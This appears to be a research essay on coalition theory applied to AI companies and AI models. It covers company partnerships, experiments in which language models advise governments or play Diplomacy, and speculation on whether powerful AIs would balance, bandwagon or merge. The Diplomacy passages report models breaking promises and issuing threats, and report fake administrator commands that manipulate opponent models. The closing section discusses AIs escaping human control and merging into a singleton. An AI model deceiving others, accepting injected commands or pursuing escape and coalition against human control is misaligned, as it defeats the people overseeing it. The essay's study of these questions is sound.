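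Besides money, the project would need about 3 million advanced chips and, at first, probably American coding agents for its engineers. The United States could withhold both, or retaliate by imposing tariffs or sharing less intelligence. Leicht thinks the allies would have to threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips in return. He considers the project the only real protection for countries that distrust the United States and think frontier AI matters greatly, but he doesn't expect them to build it.

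The most radical plan is a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Campaigners such as ControlAI want governments to prohibit it, and middle powers have a particular reason to agree, since they could end up powerless whether the United States or China built it first. They could refuse to supply chipmaking equipment to any country that went ahead. Unlike Riker's coalitions, this one would have no prize to divide and so no reason to stay small.

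Its main weakness is that an embargo would hurt the two leaders unequally. The United States relies far more than China on equipment and chips from these allies, and China is developing its own chip industry. Leicht thinks even a pause that both accepted would hurt the Americans more, because they have staked more on advanced AI. He considers a ban on superintelligence too vague to enforce and would rather ban closed loops in which AI systems improve their successors. Inspectors would still have to find out what companies were doing inside their data centres.

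## Alliances among AI companies

Scholars developed most of the theories described so far for states or political parties, but Robert Axelrod and Scott Bennett tested one of theirs on companies as well. Landscape theory, which they published in 1993, assumes that players want to share a camp with those they get on with and that large players matter more than small ones. It also assumes that players change camps one at a time, without planning ahead. Its formula for how badly a division into two camps fits its members is:

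E = the sum, over every pair of players, of (size of one × size of the other × propensity × separation)

Propensity is positive if the two players tend to work well together and negative if they tend to clash. Separation is 0 if they are in the same camp and 1 if they are in different camps. Splitting up friends therefore raises E, and splitting up enemies lowers it. Axelrod and Bennett pictured the possible divisions as a landscape with E as the height. Players move downhill until nobody can do better by switching alone, so they may settle in a valley that isn't the deepest.

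Suppose A, B and C again have strengths of 4, 3 and 2. A and B are enemies, and C gets on equally well with both, so the propensity is −1 for A and B and +1 for the other two pairs. If C joins B, E is −12 + 8, or −4. If C joins A, E is −12 + 6, or −6, which is a better fit because it is lower. C therefore joins A, the strongest player, because separation from the weaker friend adds less to E. Balancing theory and the size principle both predict that C will join B.

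### Europe in 1939 and Unix in 1988

Axelrod and Bennett applied the formula to 17 European countries. They took sizes from the Correlates of War index and propensities from ethnic conflicts, religion, border disputes, types of government and past wars. There are 65,536 ways to divide 17 countries into two camps. Only two of these were stable with data for 1936, and the one with the lower E matched the sides of the Second World War, except that it put Poland and Portugal with Germany. A random guess would do that well about once in 425 tries. The other stable division set the Soviet Union against most of Europe.

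The researchers knew who had fought whom when they chose which conflicts to count, so this is less of a forecast than it seems. The prediction also matches the sides only after Germany broke its pact with the Soviet Union in June 1941.

The companies in the second test made computers that ran Unix, an operating system owned by AT&T. Unix came in incompatible versions, so a program written for one maker's machines often failed on another's. AT&T began working with Sun Microsystems on a common version and agreed to buy a stake in Sun. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and others feared that this would give Sun an advantage, and in May 1988 they founded the Open Software Foundation. AT&T, Sun and their partners responded by forming Unix International.

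In 1995 Axelrod, Bennett and three colleagues adapted the theory to nine of these companies. They assumed that a company wants its camp to be large, because a widely used standard attracts more programs and customers, but wants few rivals in it, and especially few close ones. Two of the 256 possible divisions were stable, and one of them placed eight of the nine companies correctly. Two random guesses would do as well about 8 per cent of the time, so this is much weaker evidence than the European result.

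The two Unix groups merged in 1994, when Microsoft's new Windows NT threatened both, which looks like balancing. The theory could not have predicted the merger from relations among the nine companies, because Microsoft was not one of them.

### What a company can win

AI companies compete for several things at once. One may have the best model, another the most users and a third the largest profit. Customers also spend more on AI as it becomes useful for more kinds of work, and many buy from two or three developers, so one developer can gain without another losing. Competition is closest to zero-sum for inputs, because other developers can't use the chips and electricity that one has reserved for next year.

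A coalition of everybody wins nothing in Riker's games, but a coalition of all the companies in a market may be the most profitable one because they can take from their customers. The table shows a standard textbook model in which three identical firms choose how much to produce. A monopolist in this model would earn 100.

| Who agrees to limit output | A earns | B earns | C earns |
|---|---|---|---|
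| Nobody | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| A and B | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| All three | 33 | 33 | 33 |

A and B lose by combining, because C produces more when they produce less. The bare majority is the worst coalition to belong to, contrary to what the size principle implies. Competition law exists largely to prevent the coalition in the last row. A pair can still gain if each partner supplies something the other lacks, as in most partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies.

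An agreement between two companies may be balancing, bandwagoning for profit, or an ordinary supply deal. It is an ordinary supply deal if the companies would have signed the same contract with no company ahead.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its only cloud provider. Microsoft was at least partly balancing against Google. A month earlier, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates in an email that he was very worried about Google's lead and that Microsoft was years behind in large-scale machine learning. The email, which became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google, is good evidence of the motive because Scott was not writing for outsiders.

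The two companies have since loosened the arrangement three times.

| Date | Where OpenAI can get computing capacity and sell its models | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Microsoft gets the first chance to supply new capacity, and only its Azure cloud offers OpenAI's models to developers | Use in its own products, through 2030 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI can buy capacity anywhere, but Azure remains the only cloud for those models | Exclusive until OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a licence through 2032 |
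| April 2026 | OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, though new ones normally appear on Azure first | A non-exclusive licence through 2032 |

Microsoft (2025) announced the first change on the day OpenAI and its partners unveiled the Stargate data-centre project. According to GeekWire, the change let OpenAI work with Oracle and others on Stargate. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake in OpenAI under the October agreement at about $135 billion, or roughly 27 per cent of the company. In that agreement, OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

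Earlier terms created a commitment problem. Some of Microsoft's rights were to end once OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI's own board would decide when that had happened. OpenAI therefore stood to gain more from declaring AGI as the technology became more valuable. The October agreement assigned an independent panel of experts to check any such declaration. The April agreement then made OpenAI's payments independent of its technical progress (Microsoft, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI still pays 20 per cent of its revenue, but only until 2030 and up to a fixed total. States that distrust each other can seldom remove a disputed condition in this way, because they have no court to enforce the new contract.

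Microsoft and OpenAI have reduced their dependence on each other. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes Microsoft's own competing models, and *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reports that parts of Microsoft's Copilot assistant now use Anthropic's Claude. But Microsoft still needs OpenAI as a customer. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70 per cent. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 per cent of all Microsoft's revenue. The partnership began as a way to balance against Google, but each partner now hedges against the other.

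### Anthropic and its suppliers

Anthropic has contracts with many more suppliers, and it disclosed the terms in October 2026 when it filed to sell shares to the public. The table takes its list from *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026), published by the Chinese business news site 每经网, but uses a higher figure for Google from an amended filing, reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

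| Supplier | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent for equipment using Google's TPU chips | Five-year leases |
| SpaceX.AI | Up to $120.5 billion | Before 2029 |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to about $86 billion together | To 2033 and 2034 |
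| AMD | More than $20 billion if Anthropic takes all the capacity | First deliveries in 2027 |

Anthropic also plans to spend $125–150 billion on more TPUs between 2028 and 2031. That brings the total to about $800 billion (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

Most of these deals look like ordinary supply contracts. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes Anthropic's rush for computing power to unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork. But Downing reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Most went on research and development, which a company needs much more of when it is racing others to build the best model.

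The suppliers' investments look more like bandwagoning for profit. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an even closer link, in which $42 billion of notes from Broadcom cover Anthropic's rent for its chips. The notes' 9 per cent interest accumulates instead of being paid in cash, and a debt growing at that rate doubles in about eight years.

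Anthropic's dependence on Google shows how the fears of abandonment and entrapment apply to a company. Google supplies cloud capacity, designs the TPUs that Anthropic leases through Broadcom, owns part of Anthropic and competes with it through Gemini. When chips are scarce, Google has a reason to keep the best ones for itself. According to Rijo, Google can also make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic could therefore lose that money when sales were weak and it needed the money most.

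A firm contract reduces this danger, but it commits Anthropic too. Kahn (2026) stressed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it doesn't use the capacity, whereas its own customers can leave at any time. Spread evenly, the three minimums come to almost $3 billion a month, about twice what Anthropic spent on all its computing in the first half of 2026. This is entrapment in a looser sense than Glenn Snyder's, but he described the same trade-off for explicit treaties.

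Anthropic has made itself less dependent on Google by adding suppliers, including AMD for up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026). However, each contract with a minimum payment adds to what Anthropic would owe in a slump. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose a large customer and much of its investment, which probably protects Anthropic better than any clause in their contract.

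### Investors on both sides

These investments make it very hard to divide the industry into camps.

| Company | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic | Own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | MAI |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes, up to 12% | Nova |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Nemotron |
| Google | No | Yes | Gemini |

In landscape theory, two players are either in the same alliance or in different ones, but Microsoft is allied with both OpenAI and Anthropic while also competing with them. Suppose an investor owns 27 per cent of one developer and 3 per cent of another. If a contract worth 100 in profit moves from the first to the second, the investor loses 24. If it owned 10 per cent of each, it would lose nothing and have no reason to help either win the contract.

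Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that compares the spending plans of OpenAI and Anthropic, observes that Nvidia does business with both companies. Nvidia earns most when many developers compete for its chips, and it would suffer if Google, which designs its own, won. Its investments therefore somewhat resemble Britain's old policy of preventing any one power from dominating Europe. But Britain chose a side in each war, while Nvidia sells to all the competitors, and ordinary salesmanship would explain most of what it does.

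### Shared standards and shared threats

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a safety consortium, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. The forum is not an alliance against a leader, because its members include most of the leading companies. It also has no reason to stay small, since sharing safety methods with more members doesn't leave less for each.

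In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were sharing information through the forum to detect Chinese companies that were distilling their models. This is closer to balancing in Walt's sense, since the Chinese developers were behind but threatened to take away the advantage of being ahead. The sharing works only if nearly every leading developer takes part, because a company that wants to copy a model needs just one good source. If two developers block its accounts, it can move to a third.

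AI developers have also agreed on technical standards far more easily than the Unix companies did. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to other software and data. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced support within weeks. In December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block put the protocol and two related projects under a new Agentic AI Foundation, with Google, Microsoft and Amazon among its supporters.

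This was bandwagoning for profit, but behind a standard rather than a company. Each new user made the protocol more useful to the next, so companies had a reason to adopt it even if they didn't fear Anthropic. *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions* (van Wegberg, 2003) noted that rival standards groups may prevent an industry from agreeing on a common standard. The Unix companies formed rival groups because the operating system was a large part of what they sold. AI developers, by contrast, sell models, and a shared connector makes all of their models more useful without making them alike.

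### Coalitions around open models

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 companies, universities and other organisations to promote open AI. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were not among them. The alliance was the clearest case of balancing among AI companies, because members that were behind in closed models had an interest in the free release of good open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

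It was also a weak commitment, because members could join without giving up anything. A company that opens its models to catch up has less reason to do so once it thinks it can lead. Meta's Llama models had been the most important contribution to the cause, but in April 2026 the company released its Muse Spark model without the weights.

Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, announced in March 2026, requires more of its members. The eight founding partners include the French developer Mistral, the American start-ups Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, and India's Sarvam. Their first project was a base model that Mistral and Nvidia would develop together, train on Nvidia's computers and release openly. Mistral and Reflection may be balancing against the closed developers, whose research budgets they can't match alone. Nvidia's motive is probably commercial, since any organisation that runs a free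 model needs chips.

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. These companies benefit from one another's published methods, but they are not a coalition, because they release their models separately and compete for the same users. In July 2025, the Chinese developer StepFun and chipmakers including Huawei did form a coalition, the Model-Chip Ecosystem Innovation Alliance, to make Chinese models work well on Chinese chips. This was balancing, because American export controls threatened all the members, but they were balancing against a government's policy more than against a company.

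Open models also complicate the idea of joining a side. A start-up in California can build its product on a Chinese model without signing anything, and the model's developer may never know.

### What competition law allows

American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and European law has a similar rule. Competitors may not fix prices or divide up customers, whatever their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects. Congress has also reduced the legal risk for joint research and standard-setting, so the Frontier Model Forum and the Agentic AI Foundation are fairly safe. Their members can also exchange technical signs of distillation, but if they agreed on which customers to refuse, they might face a claim of illegal boycott.

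An agreement to slow down would be much riskier legally. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to consider an engineers' society's argument that competition itself was harmful. The society had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Developers that agreed to delay their models would be restricting output, and their justification would be much the same. They may, however, lawfully lobby together for a government to delay everybody, which is one reason a pause probably has to come from the state.

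Regulators have been more tolerant of the partnerships that tie developers to cloud companies. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in January 2025 that these deals could lock developers in and give their partners sensitive information. Britain's competition authority reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and concluded each time that it had no grounds for a full merger inquiry. Somewhat perversely, two rivals may therefore find it legally easier to share a large investor than to promise each other to be careful.

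### Two companies with the same secret

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement, which *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) describes as a rare step. According to the statement (Anthropic, 2026), researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government about the findings and restricted access to them. They are withholding their methods and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

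Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the government and the companies coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. The companies faced a common danger and public alarm, and they had no prize to divide, so their coordination was not balancing against a leader, bandwagoning or supply.

In the statement, the companies list what they are doing but make no promises to each other. They also did not agree to stop looking for such weaknesses. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. A mutual promise to stop would have been hard to check and would have raised the legal problem of an agreement to slow down.

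Either company could have made the other's secrecy pointless by publishing its methods. The coalition therefore has to include everyone who knows the secret, and each new discoverer is another member who could break it. The statement acknowledges that "American labs are not the only research labs", and a Chinese developer that found the same weaknesses would have little reason to consult Washington. Both companies therefore have good reason to support a rapid move to newer cryptographic standards, which don't share the weaknesses. Once everyone has moved, it will matter much less who else finds out. The companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

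## How language models choose sides in experiments

People chose the AI companies' partners, but researchers have also begun to test which side the companies' models choose. Language models that advise governments usually recommend balancing. When they play against one another, they show little sign of uniting against the leading player.

### Advice to governments

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, presented 100 alliance scenarios to seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each scenario offers a choice between balancing and one alternative, which is bandwagoning in 36 scenarios, buck-passing in 31 and power maximisation (an aggressive bid for dominance) in 33. The researchers turned these into about 12,000 questions by swapping the countries' names. They ran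 the three closed models five times because those models' answers vary.

Every model recommended balancing more than 70 per cent of the time. Mixtral did so 8.6 percentage points more often than Gemini, but the models did not differ significantly. Every model chose power maximisation less often than any other option, and Qwen2 had the highest rate, at 6.7 per cent.

These totals overstate the preference for balancing, because every scenario offered balancing but only about a third offered each alternative. Suppose a model chooses balancing in 75 of 100 scenarios and power maximisation in 5. Its other 20 choices must come from the 67 scenarios that offered bandwagoning or buck-passing, so it rejects balancing in 30 per cent of those.

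All seven models recommended balancing most often, whether the question named the United States, China, Britain, India or Russia. Three models made bandwagoning their second choice for Russia, while all seven made it their third for Britain. The country named mattered more when the question was about using force. When given two options, Gemini, Qwen2 and the smaller Llama advised the United States and Britain to use force more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia.

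The models' answers are hard to interpret, as one published scenario shows. A rising state is challenging the great power that has dominated the world, and a neighbour has to respond. Jensen and colleagues count opposing the challenger as balancing, but Waltz could call it siding with the strongest state. The pairs of countries in this scenario include Japan facing China and Canada facing the United States. Comparing such pairs could test Walt's theory, but Jensen and colleagues mainly report averages for each country the models advise.

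### Does anyone stop the leader in Diplomacy?

The board game Diplomacy more closely resembles balance-of-power politics. Seven players, each representing a European state, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win. They negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, and nothing enforces their promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets any language model play without special training. In the main experiment, each model tested played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model.

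After each round of negotiation, every player rated the others on a scale from enemy (−2) to ally (+2). If the players were balancing, they should have turned against whoever was growing fastest. Their ratings of a growing power did tend to fall, but its ratings of them changed more. Except for Claude Opus 4, models that gained territory increasingly rated everyone else as an enemy, while the other players stayed more neutral towards those models. OpenAI's o3 kept good relations with its neighbours even when it had a large army.

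The number of wins is better evidence than the ratings. After the researchers rewrote the prompt to encourage attack, Devstral-Small won 9 out of 10 games as France, up from 3 out of 10. It could hardly have won that often if the other six powers had combined effectively against it once it pulled ahead. They may have tried and failed, since the researchers did not count coalitions against the leader.

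Broken promises would have made a coalition against the leader difficult. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether four models kept their promises over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 broke 51 per cent. The models broke 10 to 30 per cent of their promises to stay neutral, but 60 to 78 per cent of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units, which are the two kinds players need to stop a leader.

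A coalition that did form might also be easy to split. In another experiment, the researchers started the game with all six other players regarding Turkey as an enemy, and told Turkey to win them over. Lies improved another player's rating of Turkey 11 per cent of the time. Fake administrator commands to obey Turkey succeeded 31 per cent of the time. Mistral-Small played all six opponents, and other models may be harder to fool.

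Kimi-K2 both made threats and gave in to them. As France, it threatened Devstral-Small's Italy in 1906 with a full-scale attack unless Italy pulled back two armies. Italy complied, but Kimi-K2 still invaded in 1908. When Kimi-K2 played Turkey, o3's Russia demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 gave up the city although it could have defended it, and Russia had taken Turkey's last supply centre by the autumn of 1905. As it was being eliminated, Kimi-K2 passed Russia information about Italy's plans.

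Walt would call Turkey's policy bandwagoning, while Schweller would call it capitulation. Duffy and colleagues attribute the contrast to the opponent's strength, but Kimi-K2 also played a different country from a different position. The published prompts identify players by country, not by model, so Kimi-K2 could judge its opponents only by their messages and moves. The researchers' software can replay the same position against several opponents, which would be a fairer test.

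Alliances may have limited o3's score more than opposition did. o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages, but by only 0.65 in games with them, a gap that could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that o3 tended not to take territory from its allies.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared how people and models negotiate. They took 1,000 moments from human games and had three small models write the next message. The models' tactics differed substantially from people's. The least human-like model, a version of Llama trained to imitate a reasoning model, differed most in how it discussed moves and passed on news about third players, which people need to organise against a leader. Further training on 18,420 turns of successful human dialogue narrowed the gap. The models did not play whole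 games, so it is unclear whether more human-like messages would have made them better allies.

### Sorting into teams

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 episodes in which six agents divided themselves into teams to answer a question. In the main experiment, two agents used GPT-4, two Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3. The researchers called a division stable if no agent would rather switch to another team or work alone, a condition known as Nash stability. This condition does not account for two agents leaving together, which is the usual danger to a coalition in Riker's games.

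| How agents chose | Stable divisions | Same preference when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 28% | – |
| Answering a direct question | 42% | 64% |
| Taking the best immediate payoff | 52% | 71% |
| Reasoning step by step | 58% | 74% |
| Reasoning several times and taking the majority answer | 63% | 79% |
| Comparing teams' skills, gaps, likely results and costs | 73% | 86% |

The most successful prompt listed what the agents should compare before choosing. It seems to have worked mainly by making their preferences more consistent, since agents whose preferences keep changing never settle into teams. With this prompt, groups of only Claude agents reached a stable division 81 per cent of the time, and groups of Llama agents 62 per cent.

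Agents could form stable teams and still choose badly. In the researchers' formula, a team's value is the average of its best scores in mathematics, facts and logic, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × (team size)^1.3, and the members share it equally. With the published skill scores, an agent working alone would get between 0.51 and 0.57, while nobody in a team could get more than 0.20, so every agent should have worked alone. Yet in an episode that the researchers present as a success, a lone agent joined a pair because its mathematical skill would complement their knowledge.

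Nobody in this experiment could threaten anyone else, so it doesn't test balancing.

### Tests with newer models

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared students in American graduate programmes with Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus. Both groups chose from the same menus of actions in simulations about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Across 63 decisions in the first round, the models matched the students between 25 per cent (Grok) and 54 per cent (Gemini) of the time. Across 45 decisions in the second round, the range fell to 16–33 per cent.

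Part of this fall may be due to the prompt. A model had to choose for every country in both rounds in a single answer, whereas each group of students played one country and discussed the first round's results before starting the second.

The models gave stability and de-escalation as the main reason for about a third of their choices, and rarely argued openly for balancing against a rival. But the researchers' stability category also included deterrence and the balance of power, so some of those choices may have been balancing. All six models chose significantly more severe measures in the second round, so their actions were less peaceful than their explanations.

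Newer models do not always give in to threats as Kimi-K2 did. In the war game of *Age of LLM* (2026), players refused 53 of 59 ultimatums and accepted 3. They also accepted only 3 of 46 proposed ceasefires. The game had two players, however, so neither could join a third party.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tests theories of international relations more directly, by comparing a baseline game with versions that have several powers, a fixed end or communication between the players. It also analyses the agents' private reasoning, which could help show whether a model joins the stronger side out of fear or for gain.

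An election game in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is more like the contests that Riker studied. The researchers told agents which family of models they belonged to, sometimes falsely, and had them elect a leader. In one published example, a Qwen bloc competed with a GPT bloc, and an agent campaigning for the GPT side courted another agent that held the three deciding votes. The researchers had told this campaigner, a Qwen model, that it was a Gemma. In another message, an agent warned others that a small faction might end up in the minority, which is an appeal to bandwagon.

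Training might teach models to balance. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) hypothesizes that agents increasingly build alliances around shared adversaries as training progresses, but this still needs testing.

### Whose choice is it?

A model that advises Japan to balance against China loses nothing if the advice is bad. In Diplomacy, a model plays for itself, but the prompt sets its aim. The standard prompt included instructions to achieve "world domination" and "expand aggressively". Waltz assumed that states put survival first, so a game between players with these instructions is closer to a contest among what Schweller called wolves, states that will risk their survival to expand.

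Prompts can also supply the theory that an experiment is meant to test. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the prompt for one crisis scenario included a warning that the model's partners would defect to its rival if it looked weak. A model that then stood firm may simply have accepted the premise that states bandwagon. In the bargaining game about Greenland in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a prompt that emphasised coercion raised the rate of escalation from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent, and the effect appeared in more than one family of models.

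The models' training data probably also includes much of what Waltz and Walt wrote, or at least summaries of it. The options in the published benchmark scenario include the words "balance" and "bandwagon". A model could therefore choose balancing because textbooks describe it as the normal response. High rates of balancing in such a test are weak evidence of what a model would do in an unfamiliar situation with its own resources at risk.

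The results also date quickly. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that most models of early 2025 did poorly at negotiation and cooperation. The alliance benchmark used models from 2024, and the newest models named in any of these studies, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2, were available by June 2026. Little is known about how models released since then choose allies.

### A better experiment

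Researchers could distinguish between the theories using the four-player example from the first section, in which A, B, C and D have strengths of 5, 3, 3 and 2 and a coalition needs 7 to win. The size principle predicts that D will join A, while balancing theory predicts that it will join B and C. The table shows what D would get under three sets of rules if the winners divided 100 in proportion to their strengths.

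| Rules after the first division | D's share with A | D's share with B and C |
|---|---|---|
| The game ends | **29** | 25 |
| A player with more than half can take the rest | 0 | **25** |
| The same, but software enforces the first division | **29** | 25 |

A model that joins A under the first and third rules but B and C under the second is responding to the danger A poses. One that sides with B and C every time may be repeating a textbook, or may prefer larger coalitions. The instructions should avoid the theories' vocabulary and the names of real countries. Researchers should also vary whether the model plays for itself or advises somebody else, whether its opponents are copies of itself, and whether it is told their exact strengths. They should run every version many times, and also with human players, since people in the landowner experiments also departed from the theories' predictions.

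## Would powerful AI systems balance, bandwagon or merge?

A future AI system might control chips, money or weapons that it could lose to a rival, unlike the models in the experiments so far. It would then have to choose, as weaker states do, between resisting the strongest power and joining it. Two or more AI systems might also merge, which states almost never do, by replacing their separate goals with one jointly agreed goal or successor. Nobody has observed AI systems making such a choice, so the reliability of any prediction depends on its assumptions.

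### Balancing against the leader

The argument that AI systems would balance applies Waltz's reasoning about states to them. If several systems of similar power have different goals, no authority above them enforces promises, and the strongest could dominate the rest, then the weaker ones should combine against it while they can.

There may never be several systems of similar power. *The Polarity Problem* starts from the idea that the first power-seeking general AI will have no real rivals if it gains power well before a second one appears. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks several rivals are more likely, because greater intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is hard to scale up and the competitors are close together.

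Whether weaker AI systems could together outweigh the leader depends largely on how fast their power grows. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective computing power, which reflects better algorithms as well as more and faster chips, grows about tenfold a year. If each system's power grew at that rate, one that was six months behind the leader would have about a third as much, and four such followers would together outweigh it. If power grew a hundredfold a year, it would take ten followers six months behind to match the leader.

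The premise about authority is false at present, because people can switch off the data centres that AI systems run in, and courts can punish the systems' owners. It would become true if the systems escaped human control, but even then anarchy might not last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy, and that an escaped superintelligence might end up at the top.

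An AI system whose only goal is to finish today's task loses nothing if a rival comes to dominate it next year. But most long-term goals require resources, so a system with such a goal has reason to protect its resources even if it doesn't value its own survival.

### Joining a fast-growing leader

The argument for bandwagoning is that a leader may grow so fast that resistance will soon be futile. A system that joins early can still threaten to resist, so it can ask for better terms than one that joins later.

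But the faster the leader grows, the less reason the others have to trust its terms, which is an extreme form of the commitment problem. Fast growth also gives the others a reason to fight now, while their combined strength still matters.

The leader may not want partners anyway. Genewein and colleagues list lossless copying, including of memories, among the advantages of digital intelligence. A state that conquers a province needs people to run it, but an AI system that acquires a data centre can fill it with copies of itself, so it would value a follower's chips more than the follower's partnership.

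Bandwagoning makes most sense if the leader can prove that it will keep its promises to the follower, for example by rewriting its own goal to give some weight to the follower's. The two systems would then have merged on unequal terms.

### How the idea of merging arose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could form without conquest if advanced cultures came to share the same values. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. A singleton could prevent arms races, but if it went wrong, no other society would be left to compete with it or offer a better example.

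In July 2008, the computer engineer Wei Dai applied a similar idea to AI systems on SL4, a mailing list about the future of technology. Dai's *trade or merge?* begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts. If they merge, they have to keep managers and staff working for the owners. Two AI systems could instead build a third that pursued a weighted average of their goals, then hand it everything they had. The new system would have no interests of its own, so it wouldn't need supervision. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

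Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed "unification by treaty", in which the powers that exist after superintelligence arrives agree to cooperate and so avoid wars and arms races. Such a treaty doesn't require a merger, because its members can remain separate.

### The gains from a deal

Suppose A and B are competing for resources worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the war would destroy 20. The winner would take the remaining 80, so fighting is worth 48 to A and 32 to B on average. Any split that gives A between 48 and 68 is better for both than fighting. If they share the saved 20 equally, A gets 58 and B gets 42.

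They have to roughly agree about who would win. If A put its chance of winning at 0.75 and B put its at 0.5, A would demand at least 60 and B at least 40, so neither would gain from peace. In this example, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add to less than 1.25. This is one reason to negotiate early. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book, notes that collaboration benefits from starting while nobody knows who will gain most from it.

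Even with the same estimates, A might insist on 67 and B on 51, and they would fight although both preferred peace. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that greater capability doesn't solve this kind of problem. In their illustration, each AI system does its own job perfectly, but competing booking agents reserve tables that nobody will use, restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants stand empty.

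A simple division of the resources might not last. If A got 58 and its chance of winning a fight later rose above 72.5 per cent, A would do better to attack. A merger removes this danger because neither A nor B survives as a separate system that could break the deal.

### What the systems would have to verify

Each system needs reliable information about the other's strength before they can agree on weights. But a rival could exploit that information if the talks failed, as with arms inspections. *Agenda*, a proposal for trade between AI systems and their developers, suggests a "negotiation box", in which a trusted AI delegate for each side bargains in a secure setting. Rival AI systems could use the same method if both trusted the box.

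The two AIs would then have to confirm that the successor had the agreed goal and was running the code they had inspected. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running, because both could watch the successor being built.

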